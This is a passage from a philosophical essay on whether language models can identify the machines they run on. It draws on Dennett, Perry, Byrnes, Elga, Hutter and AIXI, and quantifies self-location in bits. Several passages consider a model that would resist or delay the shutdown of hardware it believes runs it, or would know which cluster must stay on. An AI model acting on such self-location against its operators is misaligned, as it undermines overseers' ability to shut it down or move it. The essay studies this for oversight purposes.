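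The reply to Birch is convincing for self-location. A system that learns its rack number in one sentence and acts on it in the next must carry the information forward, and the stored states do carry it. This doesn't show that the conversation is the right candidate in every case. *Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) proposes four levels for counting language models, and Beckmann and Butlin themselves add candidates based on personas, which are stable characters that a model adopts.

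For an overseer, the useful meaning of "my own hardware" is the machines whose continued running matters to the system's objective. If the objective is to finish a task in one conversation, shutting down the rack running it is a threat only when no other machine can take over. If the objective needs copies of the weights to exist for years, losing one rack hardly matters, but an order to delete every copy does. A developer also has some influence over which machines matter. Suppose a confined system has one copy, on one dedicated cluster, and spends months on one problem. The weights, the copy and the conversation are then all on the same chips, and a system that identified the cluster would know exactly what had to stay switched on. That knowledge would be much less useful to a system whose operator moved its work between sites every few minutes.

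### The machine a model can inspect

Daniel Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978) separates the place where someone thinks from the place where he acts. The narrator, also called Dennett, agrees to recover a warhead buried under Tulsa. Its radiation damages only brains, so surgeons first move his brain to a vat in Houston and connect it to his body by radio. Standing in front of the vat, he tries to think "here I am, in the vat", but cannot help thinking that he is outside it, looking at his brain. He considers whether he is where his body is, where his brain is, or where his point of view is. The third answer attracts him most, but he worries that it seems to make him infallible about his own location, since people do get lost.

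Similarly, a model that uses tools can act on one machine while running on another. For example, OpenAI's programming agent Codex CLI runs commands on the user's computer, while OpenAI's servers run the model. *Prompt Caching 201* says Codex puts details of the sandbox (the restricted space where commands run) and the working environment into the model's prompt, and adds a message when, for instance, the working directory changes. These details describe where the commands run and give the model no information about OpenAI's servers.

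Suppose a model runs a command on a user's laptop to list its processors, and the list correctly shows no accelerator. If the model concludes "I am running on a laptop with no accelerator", it is wrong, because it has falsely assumed that the machine running its commands is also the machine computing the model. This mistake would be harder to notice inside a data centre. The operator might run the model's commands on a machine in rack 30 while rack 12 computes the model. Further commands would correctly report the serial number, temperature and fault history of the machine in rack 30. A model that mistook this machine for its own might try to delay the shutdown of rack 30, even though the shutdown would only take away its tools, and ignore a notice about rack 12.

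Sometimes a model and its tools run on the same machine. For example, a hobbyist may run a small open-weight model on a desktop computer and let it execute commands there. The list of processors then describes the machine computing the model. But a model that always assumes its tools run on its own machine would be right here only by luck, so its belief would not be knowledge.

Dennett's story also suggests a charitable reading of the mistake. If "where I am" means where one observes and acts, a model that claims to be on the laptop may be as right as Dennett was when he felt he was in Tulsa, even though the laptop isn't doing the model's computation. "Where are you running?" can be read either way, so an evaluator should instead ask which machine is doing the model's arithmetic.

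Later in the story, technicians build a computer duplicate of Dennett's brain that receives the same signals and runs in step with it. Dennett can flip a switch to change which one controls his body, and he notices no difference. Moving a conversation between servers running the same model is much the same, apart from small numerical differences between devices.

### Whether a model's "I" refers to the model

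The candidates for "me" matter to a model's reports only if its first-person sentences are about the system producing them. This requires the "I" in a report to pick out the system that produces the report. Šekrst (2026), drawing on Perry and Lewis, calls this the Reference Condition in *Who Put the I in AI?*

Šekrst tested the condition on two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Their developers released checkpoints, which are versions saved during pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. For the main comparison, she used 34 checkpoints from Pythia and 32 from OLMo 2, along with three versions of OLMo 2 from the later training that turned it into a chat assistant. She collected about 90,000 continuations, most of them from prompts about ten claims, such as being conscious or being made of parameters. She put these claims to the models in five ways, including as a plain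 question and as part of a story about a chatbot.

Pythia's training text contained almost no chatbot transcripts. A speaker described itself as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations from its smaller version, and Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. When asked "Are you conscious?", the model might continue as a person discussing meditation. OLMo 2 had been trained on chatbot text, and before its assistant training it mentioned AI systems in the third person in 29% of continuations. It described itself as an AI 765 times, but 74% of these cases came from the story about a chatbot. Šekrst concludes that it had learned to write about machines that talk about themselves, but not to speak as one.

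Assistant training raised the number of continuations with a first-person AI description from about 6 to 195 for every hundred that mentioned an AI in the third person. The descriptions still depended heavily on the prompt. When asked plainly whether it was conscious, the finished assistant denied it in 23 of 25 answers, but when told to ignore its guidelines, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries. Removing the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak reduced first-person AI descriptions from 33.8% of continuations to 5.2%.

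Šekrst concludes that the Reference Condition fails for the models that had only pretraining. She does not say that it fails for assistants, because an assistant's "I" arguably refers to the deployed system whatever the assistant says about itself. Her models were small, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and she does not claim that the results settle the matter for commercial systems. The results do show that a model can write fluently about an AI's nature before its "I" refers to anything in particular.

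Her second requirement, the Causation Condition, bears more directly on hardware. A report is evidence of a state only if that state helped to produce it. She compares the test sentence "I run on GPUs today" with "I feel anxious today". A model could assign a high probability to the sentence about GPUs simply because its training text often connects AI with GPUs. An operator that serves the same model on several kinds of chip could test this by asking each copy what it runs on. If the copies on TPUs also answered "GPUs", the answer would reflect that association and would not be evidence of self-location.

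## Whether engineering competence forces a system to locate itself

A model that can design a GPU has learned far more than that GPUs and AI often appear together in text. It understands the chip's memory, timing and typical failures, and it may seem that a model with enough of this skill could hardly fail to recognise the machine that runs it. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Good hardware engineering requires accurate knowledge of the relevant machines.
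2. The machine that runs the system is one of them.
3. Sufficiently accurate knowledge of that machine shows that its behaviour matches the system's own computation.
4. A system that finds such a match will know the machine as its own.

If all four are true, a system that is good enough at hardware engineering will know which machine is running it. But engineering skill could "force" this knowledge in three senses. The skill might logically entail the knowledge, so that having the skill without the knowledge would be a contradiction. The skill might give the system evidence about which machine it runs on. Or the training that produces the skill might also reward self-location, so that systems tend to acquire both. One of these can be true without another. For example, knowing how to drive does not entail knowing the way home, but nearly every driver learns the way home because they often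 drive there.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true, but "relevant machines" can mean kinds of machines or individual machines. An engineer who designs a memory controller needs to know how often storage cells fail across many thousands of chips, because the design has to work in all of them. The fault history of one chip in rack 12 would hardly help her, though a maintenance engineer may need little else.

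For a design task, premise 2 therefore holds only in a weak sense. If a model runs on H100s, its general knowledge of H100s is true of its own chips, but it may know nothing specific to those chips. Similarly, a cardiologist's general knowledge of hearts is true of her own heart, though she may never have seen a scan of it. A model that maintains a thousand machines, including the one that runs it, fully satisfies premise 2 because it has a file on that machine. The argument is strongest for this maintenance model.

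Premise 3 requires a comparison, so the model needs information about both sides of it. A record of what the machine in rack 12 is computing would help more than its temperatures and error counts, which look like those from any other rack. Suppose the monitoring software stores the text each machine produces, and the file on rack 12 contains the same half-finished report about a cooling pump that the maintenance model is writing. The model can compare the two because a language model takes the text it has written so far as input when it produces the next word. It doesn't need a complete simulation of itself, which would have to contain a simulation of the simulation, and so on without end. But if the operator runs a second copy on the same input in rack 13, both files will contain the same half-finished report, and the match won't be unique.

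Premise 4 is the weakest. The model can learn where it is from the match only if it takes the report in its input to be *its own*. If it does, and no other file matches, it has a strong reason to believe that rack 12 is running it. If it doesn't, it has learned only that the same report exists in two places, and it might tell the operator that somebody is duplicating work. It would be like Perry looking in the supermarket mirror without recognizing himself.

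The argument works if we assume that the system already counts some computation or text as its own and that only one machine matches that computation or text. Neither assumption follows from engineering competence.

### Why no amount of engineering knowledge entails self-location

The gap is logical, as the centred worlds in the two-rack example show. Facts about how chips behave, and about either rack described from outside, are the same for the copies in racks 12 and 13. No collection of these facts, however large, entails "I am running in rack 12", which is true for only one of the copies. Lewis's two gods are the extreme case, because they know every such fact.

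Even if the world contained only one computer, a system could know everything about that computer and still not conclude that the computer is running it. The system would also need to believe that it is itself a computation. This is a very modest belief about oneself, but it would be enough in a world with one computer.

Byrnes built a safety proposal on this gap. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, he calls a system self-unaware if its world model doesn't contain the system, its parts or its consequences as "specially-flagged entities". The system may still represent these things, but only in the way it represents everything else. In his example of the supercomputer in Mexico, the system can learn about the AI project running there from the news, as it could about any other project. But its world model contains nothing for the word "me" to refer to, so it does not wonder whether the project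 is itself. Likewise, while it is consolidating its knowledge of anthropology, its world model doesn't include the fact that it is doing so.

Byrnes takes the example further than the argument from engineering requires by supposing that the system has supplied a cure for cancer and that newspapers everywhere report on the famous oracle in Mexico. The system, which still reads the internet, would now have good reason to model this oracle, and might even read its own source code. If asked how somebody might cure Alzheimer's disease, it could answer that the scientists in Mexico will put the question to their oracle. It would be predicting its own behaviour, imperfectly, while treating that behaviour as just another fact about Mexico. Such a system would satisfy premises 1 and 2, and much of premise 3, without reaching the conclusion.

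His main claim is that one cannot derive a first-person perspective from "any amount of third-person information", and he compares it to Hume's principle that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". His claim is correct as a claim about entailment, and it agrees with the argument from centred worlds. But the safety proposal depends on the stronger claim that a system trained on third-person information will not form a first-person perspective by some other route. Training favours useful guesses, and a first-person perspective may be one even if it doesn't follow from the data.

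Byrnes later corrected the post in two places, and both corrections bear on this stronger claim. His original example of a self-unaware system was any system that takes an input, performs a deterministic computation and returns an output. He reasoned that the answer is the same wherever the computation happens. A commenter objected that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which Byrnes classed as self-aware, can also be a deterministic program. Byrnes withdrew the example because it did not fit the definition used in the rest of the post, which depends on what a system's world model contains rather than how its program runs.

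The other correction matters more for trained systems. Byrnes had imagined a hypercomputer that uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable way of predicting the data and favours the simplest. He had said that its world model would not contain a statement like "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction". But the hypercomputer only selects a predictive algorithm, and he later realised that the question is whether the *selected algorithm* is self-unaware, which is not obvious. Similarly, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights has no concept of itself, but we cannot infer from this whether the finished network has one.

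The commenter also doubted Byrnes's two more practical designs, a descendant of the language model GPT-2 and an algorithm modelled on the human neocortex. To the commenter, the second sounded like a description of humans, who are self-aware. The commenter accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably avoid the dangers of agency and disputed only whether anyone could build one. Byrnes replied with an example of the kind of belief he wanted to keep out, "I am a predictive world-model", probably running on some hardware somewhere. A system could hold this belief without knowing anything about the hardware, and could then start searching the news for AI projects that might be running it. Engineering knowledge would make the search much more effective but would not give the system the belief that prompts the search.

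### Better reasoning as a source of evidence

Engineering knowledge may still support a conclusion about a system's own location, even though it doesn't entail one. It helps the system use evidence about where it is running. For example, a model whose totals keep disagreeing can recognise the pattern that a failing memory bank produces, and look in the maintenance log for a machine with that fault. A model that knew nothing about memory might learn nothing from the same totals and log. But engineering skill only makes existing evidence more informative, so the skilled model would learn nothing about its location either if its arithmetic were sound and it had no log.

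In *The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo and colleagues make the broader claim that better reasoning in general can lead to situational awareness, and they describe three routes. In deduction, a system derives conclusions from what it already accepts about itself. In induction, it notices regularities across its interactions, such as the methodical way evaluators probe a model. In abduction, it looks for the best explanation of what it observes. For example, a system might conclude that it is a language model with fixed weights because its knowledge stops at a certain date, it writes one word after another, and it remembers nothing between conversations.

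Some of Sahoo and colleagues' examples of deduction are invalid. In one, the system starts from the premise that models trained on human feedback produce outputs that people prefer, observes that its own outputs are like this, and concludes that it was probably trained on human feedback. They label this modus ponens, which infers Q from "if P then Q" and P. But the system is inferring P from Q, which is not a valid deduction, though it can still be a reasonable guess at the best explanation, depending on what else might produce such outputs. Their inference about failing a safety evaluation does end with a valid deduction, but the premise that the conversation is an evaluation is a guess of the same kind. A system that got better at deduction would reject such guesses as proofs, but it would also need good judgement about evidence to decide how confident to be in them, given the alternative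 explanations.

This affects their theorem that improving a system's reasoning never lowers its situational awareness. The proof relies on the claim that a better reasoner can still derive everything it could derive before. That is true of deduction from fixed premises, but not of guesses at the best explanation, which a better reasoner often gives up. A model that has listed the processors on a user's laptop might conclude that it is running there. If it reasoned better, it would realize that its tools and its weights may be on different machines, and would drop the belief. The model would then be more accurate, because the belief was false, but it would have fewer conclusions about itself.

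Sahoo and colleagues also propose that the three kinds of improvement multiply. If δ_D, δ_I and δ_A are the improvements in deduction, induction and abduction, they take the increase in situational awareness to be proportional to

(1 + δ_D)(1 + δ_I)(1 + δ_A) − 1.

Improving each of the three factors by 10% raises their product by 33.1% (1.1³ − 1), compared with 30% if one factor improves by 30% and the others stay the same. For small improvements, the formula therefore makes balanced improvement only slightly more dangerous, though they call it disproportionately dangerous. They offer no measurements to support the formula.

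They argue more convincingly that a developer could not prevent a system from reasoning about itself by removing text about it from its training data. They point out that such reasoning requires only general rules of inference and some premises about oneself, and that a conversation can supply the premises, because the system can observe what kinds of questions it receives and how it tends to answer them. This partly meets the objection that a confined system might start without any premises about itself, since every system that reads its own earlier output can draw some from it.

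For hardware, though, these premises mainly support conclusions about the *kind* of system a model is. A model that has inferred from its behaviour that it is a large language model can use its engineering knowledge to add that such models usually run on accelerators, and perhaps guess which types. It cannot tell from these premises whether it is running in rack 12 or rack 13, because the conversation would read the same in either. Sahoo and colleagues state that they are not claiming that current models are dangerously situationally aware.

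### What training rewards

Most language models first learn by predicting text that developers collected beforehand. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (Byrnes, 2019) describes how, after a bad prediction, the training procedure changes the model so that it would have been more likely to get that prediction right. The correct next word in a textbook on semiconductor physics is the same whichever machine is doing the training, so predicting fixed text does not reward a model for knowing that the machine is in rack 12. Anything the model did learn about its training machines would usually be out of date once the operator had copied the weights to other machines. A habit of looking for signs of its location could survive the move, but training would instil that habit only if a task rewarded it.

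The objection to Byrnes is that a system predicts better if it knows that it affects the world. This is true when the data depend on the system's own outputs, as they did once the oracle in Mexico had become famous. To predict tomorrow's headlines, the oracle has to estimate what "the oracle in Mexico" will tell the scientists. If it recognised that oracle as itself, it could replace the estimate with the answer it was about to give. So a system has an incentive to locate itself if it keeps learning from news about its own answers, but not if it learns only from text collected before training started.

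About two weeks after his oracle post, Byrnes wrote that cutting off a system's information about itself could make a good world model harder to build, because it seems useful for a system to track how it formed its beliefs. This kind of self-knowledge would help an engineering model too. If it has a record that a failure rate came from a single old data sheet, it can check the figure when the design starts to look wrong. But that record doesn't have to include information about the machine that stores it.

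In November 2022, one researcher expected that doing science would push an AI system toward situational awareness and goal-directedness more than other subjects would. Forming hypotheses, designing experiments and evaluating results all go better with planning, so the researcher thought training would select for systems that plan. The researcher started a project to study AI systems for science, but was eventually unable to say why the same argument would not apply equally to a system that follows a recipe, since cooking also seems to require continuity and the ability to cope when something goes wrong. The researcher concluded, from reconsidering the argument rather than from an experiment, that science was probably not special in this respect. The comparison with cooking suggests looking for the pressure in how a system works, for instance whether it acts over a long period and has to correct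 its own mistakes, rather than in the subject it works on.

### Acting on one's surroundings without representing oneself

Even when a task depends on the system's own machine, the system may not need to represent that machine to do the task well. In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry imagines an isolated people living in a place he calls Z-land. They never travel, never hear from anyone elsewhere, and have no name for where they live. When one of them sees rain and says "It is raining", the others shut their windows and take umbrellas. Whether the remark is true depends on the weather in Z-land, but nothing in their words or thoughts stands for Z-land. They don't need to represent it, because all the rain they hear about and all the windows they can shut are there. In Perry's terms, their belief *concerns* Z-land without being *about* it.

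Whether the belief is true still depends on the place. Esnaola argues that some philosophers have misread Perry here, and that on Perry's view the unmentioned place is part of the truth conditions. If it is dry in Z-land, then "It is raining" is false when a Z-lander says it, even if it is raining elsewhere.

A model could depend on its own machine in a similar way. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes mentions a computer that takes longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0. He writes that a system with access to the timing will find the pattern and use it to predict better. The system would then be exploiting a quirk of its own hardware, but it would need only a rule such as "after a slow read, expect a 1", which doesn't refer to the machine.

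Once Z-landers have a telephone, they must distinguish rain where they are from rain elsewhere. Otherwise, when a relative calls from another valley and says that it is raining, they will shut their windows for nothing. A model that reads records from many machines is in a similar position, because it must distinguish records about its own machine from records about others.

### A scheduler that must account for itself

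The best case for training pressure towards self-location is a task whose score depends on the machine running the system. For example, a model might assign jobs to the racks of a data centre while running on part of one rack itself. If it sends a heavy job to that rack, it slows itself down and delays every later assignment. The developer trains it to finish the whole list of jobs as quickly as possible, so a version that keeps heavy jobs off its own rack will score higher.

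The scheduler can do this without locating itself. If it always runs in rack 12 during training, it can learn that heavy jobs in rack 12 cause delays, as if this were a quirk of the rack. When the operator moves it to rack 13, it will keep protecting rack 12. If the operator moves it often during training, it may learn to protect whichever rack hosts the job labelled "scheduler". This rule will still work after each move, but it identifies the rack by a description, just as Perry's belief about the only bearded philosopher in the store identifies a person by one.

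The description stops being enough when the operator runs two schedulers with the same label, one in rack 12 and one in rack 13, and each has to name the rack that it should keep clear for itself. Say that both receive identical input, and that the trained model names rack 12 with probability *p*. The copy in rack 12 is then right with probability *p* and the copy in rack 13 with probability 1 − *p*. Their average accuracy is

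(*p* + 1 − *p*) / 2 = 1/2,

whatever *p* is. Training cannot improve on this, no matter how long it lasts or how much the model knows about hardware. If the developer adds each copy's rack number to its input, perfect accuracy becomes possible, and training now rewards the model for using the number. So the pressure has an effect only if something that differs between the copies reaches them.

The developer could also solve the problem without telling either copy where it is. The software that carries out the model's commands could accept the instruction "keep the local machine clear" and apply it to whichever machine is running that copy. Both copies would then correctly give the same instruction. Anderson and Perlis's *The roots of self-awareness* helps to answer whether the model would then represent its own machine.

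They turn Perry's shopper into a robot called JP-B4, which is leaking oil. The robot follows a rule for leaking robots: find the robot, grab it and tow it to the repair shop. If the sentence "I am leaking oil" enters its memory, JP-B4 will look for a robot named "I" and report that it cannot find one. But if its program makes an exception for the name "JP-B4" and has it drive to the shop instead, the sentence "JP-B4 is leaking oil" will get it repaired. The word "I" is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-representation, which depends on how a symbol connects to action. By their definition, a symbol is a self-representation if the system uses it to represent something, that thing is the system, and any action the system directs at the thing under that symbol is performed on the system itself.

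They also explain how information could become attached to such a symbol. A robot that sees many robots through its camera has to work out which one it is. But a sensor in its own elbow measures only that elbow, so its designers can have every reading stored under "JP-B4" automatically, without the robot having to infer whose elbow it is.

By this definition, "local" might be a self-representation for the scheduler, or at least a representation of its machine as its own. If fault readings from the machine arrive labelled "local", and the model uses them to decide what to do with "the local machine", the symbol is used both to gather information about that machine and to direct actions at it. This would be self-location without a name or an address, like that of Elwood Fritchey, who knew that he was hungry but not that he was Elwood. To apply to itself a notice that technicians will shut down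 rack 12 on Tuesday, the scheduler would still need the premise that the local machine is the machine in rack 12.

Anderson and Perlis state as a general principle that a system needs some way of registering whether information concerns itself or something else if it must respond differently in the two cases. A task therefore gives a system reason to adopt the linking premise when information about its machine arrives under a name that doesn't mark the machine as its own, and the right response depends on whether it is. For example, a scheduler might have to save its own work before a shutdown but learn of shutdowns only from a list of rack numbers. Designing the racks' power supplies is not such a task, because the right design doesn't depend on whether the model doing the work runs on those racks.

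### Programs that keep running

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that self-awareness would be useful to some programs and useless to others. McCarthy (2004) argues that it helps people achieve their goals and will be important for advanced computer systems too. He adds that programs could have much more of it than people do, since a designer can let a program read any part of the machine's state. McCarthy (1995) made a stronger claim about robots. He said they would need knowledge of their own minds to carry out the tasks people give them.

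His examples are practical ones. A theorem prover might notice that it is slow because it keeps proving equivalent lemmas, and change its approach. A machine might know that it will be aware of a low battery whenever it has one, which McCarthy writes as

Knows(*Machine*, ∀*s*′ (LowBattery(*s*′) → Aware(LowBattery(*s*′))), *s*),

where *s* is the machine's present situation and *s*′ is any situation. If a sensor is broken, it might instead know that it could have a low battery without being aware of it. McCarthy thought that beliefs of the form "If X happens, I will be aware of Y" would be much more useful than the belief that one is aware of being aware. An engineering system might want such a belief about its memory. As long as it can rely on receiving a warning when a bank fails, it can trust its figures in the meantime.

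In the slides *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?*, from the same year, McCarthy (2004) lists battery state and remaining memory as easy kinds of self-awareness, and counts the machine's specifications as straightforward. Reading these is simple for a program that controls its own machine, because its designer decides what it can read and the readings come from the right machine. McCarthy also raises the harder problem of a driving program called AutoCar1, which can use "I" in its own reasoning while people refer to it by name. A logical theory must state how the two descriptions are related, which is the linking premise again. In McCarthy's approach the designer writes this premise down, but a system that learns from text would have to find it some other way.

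McCarthy also wrote in his notes that self-awareness was unlikely to be feasible or useful for a program that "just computes an answer", and more likely to be both for a program that maintains a persistent activity. Hardware engineering includes both kinds of work. A model that receives a specification, returns a circuit and stops is computing an answer, however difficult the circuit is. If the same model runs a design project for months, it has to ration its computing time, save its work before machines go down and work out why a simulation has stalled. An operator could leave those tasks to ordinary scheduling software and have the model do only the engineering, in which case the model would gain much less from learning where it runs.

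## How much evidence it takes to pick out one's own device

A model that runs a design project for months will read many records about machines, such as fault logs, temperature readings and shutdown notices. Some of them may concern the machine it runs on. Probability theory can measure how much these records help identify that machine.

### Bayes's rule over candidate devices

Suppose the model has a list of devices that might be running it. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, takes this form:

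P(I am on *d* | *E*) ∝ P(*E* | I am on *d*) × P(I am on *d*)

Here *d* is one device on the list, *E* is the evidence, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(I am on *d*) is the prior, the probability that the model gave to running on *d* before it had the evidence. P(*E* | I am on *d*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if *d* were running the model. The model multiplies the two for each device, then scales the products so that they add up to 1. Each scaled product is that device's new probability.

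Evidence changes these probabilities only if its likelihood differs between devices, so reading a general textbook on chips leaves them all where they were.

Suppose a fleet has 98,304 accelerators, a third of each of three types. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the model fits on one accelerator, stays there, and starts with a prior of 1/98,304 for each. One bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely candidates, so picking out one device takes log₂ 98,304 ≈ 16.6 bits. That is little enough to fit in five hexadecimal digits, which can hold 20 bits.

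If the model learns which type of device it runs on, it gains log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits and 32,768 candidates remain. It needs another 15 bits to pick out its own device, so the type supplies about a tenth of the evidence required.

A fault can reveal more than the type. Suppose the model's totals keep disagreeing in a way that only a failing memory bank would cause, and the model knows that 96 devices in the fleet have this fault. It can then rule out all the other devices, which gives it 10 bits of evidence.

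### A serial number and the linking premise

Now suppose the model opens a maintenance log that contains one device's serial number. The number distinguishes that device from all the others, but it supplies the full 16.6 bits only if the linking premise is true, that is, if the log is about the machine running the model.

Say the model gives the linking premise a probability of 0.5. Otherwise, it assumes, someone picked the log at random from the whole fleet, and the log is no guide to where the model runs. The probability that the model is on the named device is then

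0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/98,304 ≈ 0.500005.

The other 98,303 devices share the remaining half, at about five in a million each. If the premise has probability *q* instead of 0.5, the result is *q* + (1 − *q*)/98,304, which is almost exactly *q* unless *q* is tiny. The model can therefore be only about as confident of its location as it is of the link.

The model needs evidence about whether the log concerns its own machine. For example, the log might record a memory error at the moment when the model's own totals went wrong. If such a coincidence has a probability of 0.9 when the log concerns the model's machine and 0.01 when it does not, the odds that it does rise from even to 90 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. A longer serial number would not make this link more probable, and neither would a second log from the same source if either both logs concern the model's machine or neither does.

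If the model assigns probability 1 to the log having been picked at random, *q* is zero and the probability that the named device is the model's own stays at 1/98,304, so the serial number is no evidence of where the model runs. To reach even odds, the model would need about 16.6 bits of evidence from another source, such as how the log came to be in its input. A sentence from the operator, "this log describes the machine you run on", could provide that much if the model has good reason to trust it. When the model reads hardware details through its tools, a sensible value for *q* is the share of similar deployments in which the tools and the model run on the same machine.

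### Where the prior comes from

The equal prior in the fleet example needs a justification, and it has one if scheduling software places the model on a device at random. In *Against Self-Location* (2024), the philosopher Emily Adlam calls this kind of uncertainty superficially self-locating. Her example is waking without an alarm and not knowing the time. In each possible world she wakes at exactly one time, and biological processes determine which, so her probabilities should reflect those processes.

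A model's probabilities should likewise reflect how the scheduler assigns jobs. Suppose the scheduler sends half of all jobs to one type of accelerator and a quarter to each of the other two. A device of the favoured type has a prior of 1/65,536 and takes 16 bits to pick out, while any other device takes 17. Even a strong scheduling preference changes the number of bits very little.

Adlam contrasts this with *pure* self-locating uncertainty, in which all the candidates exist in the same possible world and are in indistinguishable states. Two copies of the bridge model running in racks 12 and 13 on identical input are in this position. Knowing which racks the scheduler tends to use doesn't help either copy work out which rack it is in, because the scheduler used both.

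Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), argues that each copy should give the two racks equal probability. In his story, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he learns from a truthful message that its senders have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate is reading the same message and will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should give even odds to being the duplicate, and should surrender. The principle covers only candidates within one possible world, so it does not require anyone to give even odds to being a brain in a vat in another.

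His argument uses a man called Al, who goes to sleep knowing that researchers will toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and will duplicate him however it lands. Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. The probability of heads, given that he is Al, is also 10%, because the duplication does not depend on the coin.
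3. The probability of heads, given that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails, is 10% as well.

The second and third claims imply, respectively, that "Al and tails" and "duplicate and tails" are each nine times as probable as "Al and heads". The two tails cases are therefore equally probable, and since they add up to 90%, each gets 45%. "Al and heads" gets a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "duplicate and heads". So Al should be 50% confident that he is Al.

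The third claim is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga changes the story so that the researchers let only Al wake after heads and only the duplicate wake after tails. Whoever wakes knows that one of the two cases in the third claim is true. Elga says that this person has learned nothing about the coin, and so should still give heads a probability of 10%.

Brian Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), replies that this treats ignorance as if it were known odds. A roulette player has reason to give each slot the same probability, but nobody has such a reason to give a precise probability to a nuclear attack this century. Weatherson thinks uncertainty about which duplicate one is is more like uncertainty about the attack. Whoever wakes in Elga's changed story learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, and this may make the coin as uncertain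 as his identity. Similarly, suppose Jane knows that Mack rolled a fair die to choose a horse, and then hears that the horse won. The probability that the die landed on 2 was one in six, but now it depends on how good horse 2 was, and Jane knows nothing about horses.

Weatherson would represent such uncertainty by a range of probabilities. Symmetry requires that racks 12 and 13 get the same range, but it could be 0.4 to 0.6, or even 0 to 1. If a copy that starts with 0.4 to 0.6 receives a signal 99 times as likely in rack 12 as in rack 13, its range for rack 12 narrows to between about 0.985 and 0.993. A range from 0 to 1 would not narrow, so a copy that started there could learn its rack only from evidence that completely ruled one rack out.

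Weatherson also describes a woman with infinitely many duplicates, each with a serial number in invisible ink. Indifference gives each number a probability of zero, although she is certain to have one of them. He admits that this argument is not conclusive, and no operator will run infinitely many copies, but his point about ignorance is harder to dismiss. Adlam goes further, arguing that no assignment of probabilities is rationally compelling in the pure case, because in a bet they only reflect the bettor's goals. A copy that wants both copies to do well on average should bet as if the racks were equally likely, but a copy that cares only about the outcome in rack 12 should bet as if it were there.

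Elga's principle does imply that copying a conversation can create uncertainty about which device is running it. Suppose a transcript correctly identifies the device, and the operator then duplicates the conversation onto a second device and continues both. Each copy reads the same statement, which is now true of only one of them. According to Elga, a copy that knows about the duplication should give the statement a probability of 0.5. Elga was uneasy that, by the same reasoning, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by building hundreds of matching brains in advance, each to be tortured if it *did* surrender, and his enemies could have responded by building thousands to be tortured if they did not.

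### Counting the bits that locate an observer

Another approach to the prior starts from simplicity. Marcus Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of the universe is incomplete until it includes the observer's location. His extreme example is the string made by writing the binary numbers one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. Every finite pattern occurs somewhere in this string, including a complete description of our universe. The rule for writing the string is very short, but we can't use it to predict anything until we specify where in the string we are, which takes as many digits as the description itself.

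Hutter therefore measures a theory by the combined length of two programs, one that generates the universe and one that extracts the observer's experience from it. Among the theories that fit the observations, he prefers the one with the smallest total. Locating something within our universe takes few bits. By his rough count, it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more for the Earth among the planets, and 33 for one person among seven billion. The 16.6 bits needed to pick out an accelerator are similarly few.

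In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel argue that an observer needs a rule for translating physical states, such as voltages, into what it observes, in addition to an address. They think this rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. They add that a short description can still be slow to find, and give the example of a game in which a player must guess a password and learns only whether each guess is right. A model that had to find its accelerator this way would need about 49,000 guesses on average, even though someone who knew the answer could give it in five characters.

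Hutter's method compares theories for an observer who already has a stream of observations and regards them as its own. It counts the information needed to specify the observer's location, but does not explain how a system comes to treat any data as its own.

### An ideal reasoner that leaves itself out

Hutter also invented AIXI, the idealised agent to which Bensinger imagined attaching a transistor scanner. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It revises these weights as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them.

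AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of those environments can contain a machine that computes AIXI. AIXI therefore assigns a prior of zero to "I am on *d*" for every device *d*. Under Bayes's rule, a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so no log or serial number could raise that probability.

This leads to the anvil problem. A robot controlled by something like AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen, because it does not believe that its future choices depend on what is inside the head. *The Problem with AIXI* considers teaching the robot caution by punishing it whenever it approaches a cliff. The robot might notice that a trainer's hand moves towards a button before each punishment, and conclude that the cliff is harmless when no trainer is there.

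Commenters on that essay were less worried. One imagined AIXI discovering a computer whose outputs always match its own. AIXI could make a trivial change to the computer, find that the world now followed the computer's output instead of its own choice, and learn to protect the machine. Another, who had discussed the problem with Hutter, said Hutter thought it would not matter in practice, because an agent with a camera can watch its own hand write and so model most of its hardware. In both replies the agent protects a particular device because it is useful, without any linking premise. Bensinger doubts that this is enough, because AIXI might expect to keep influencing the world in some other way after its body was gone.

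The zero prior comes from AIXI's design and does not apply to language models. Their training text contains many descriptions of AI systems running on accelerators, so a language model can at least represent the hypothesis that it is one of these systems. The anvil problem is therefore weak evidence that a real model would fail to locate itself.

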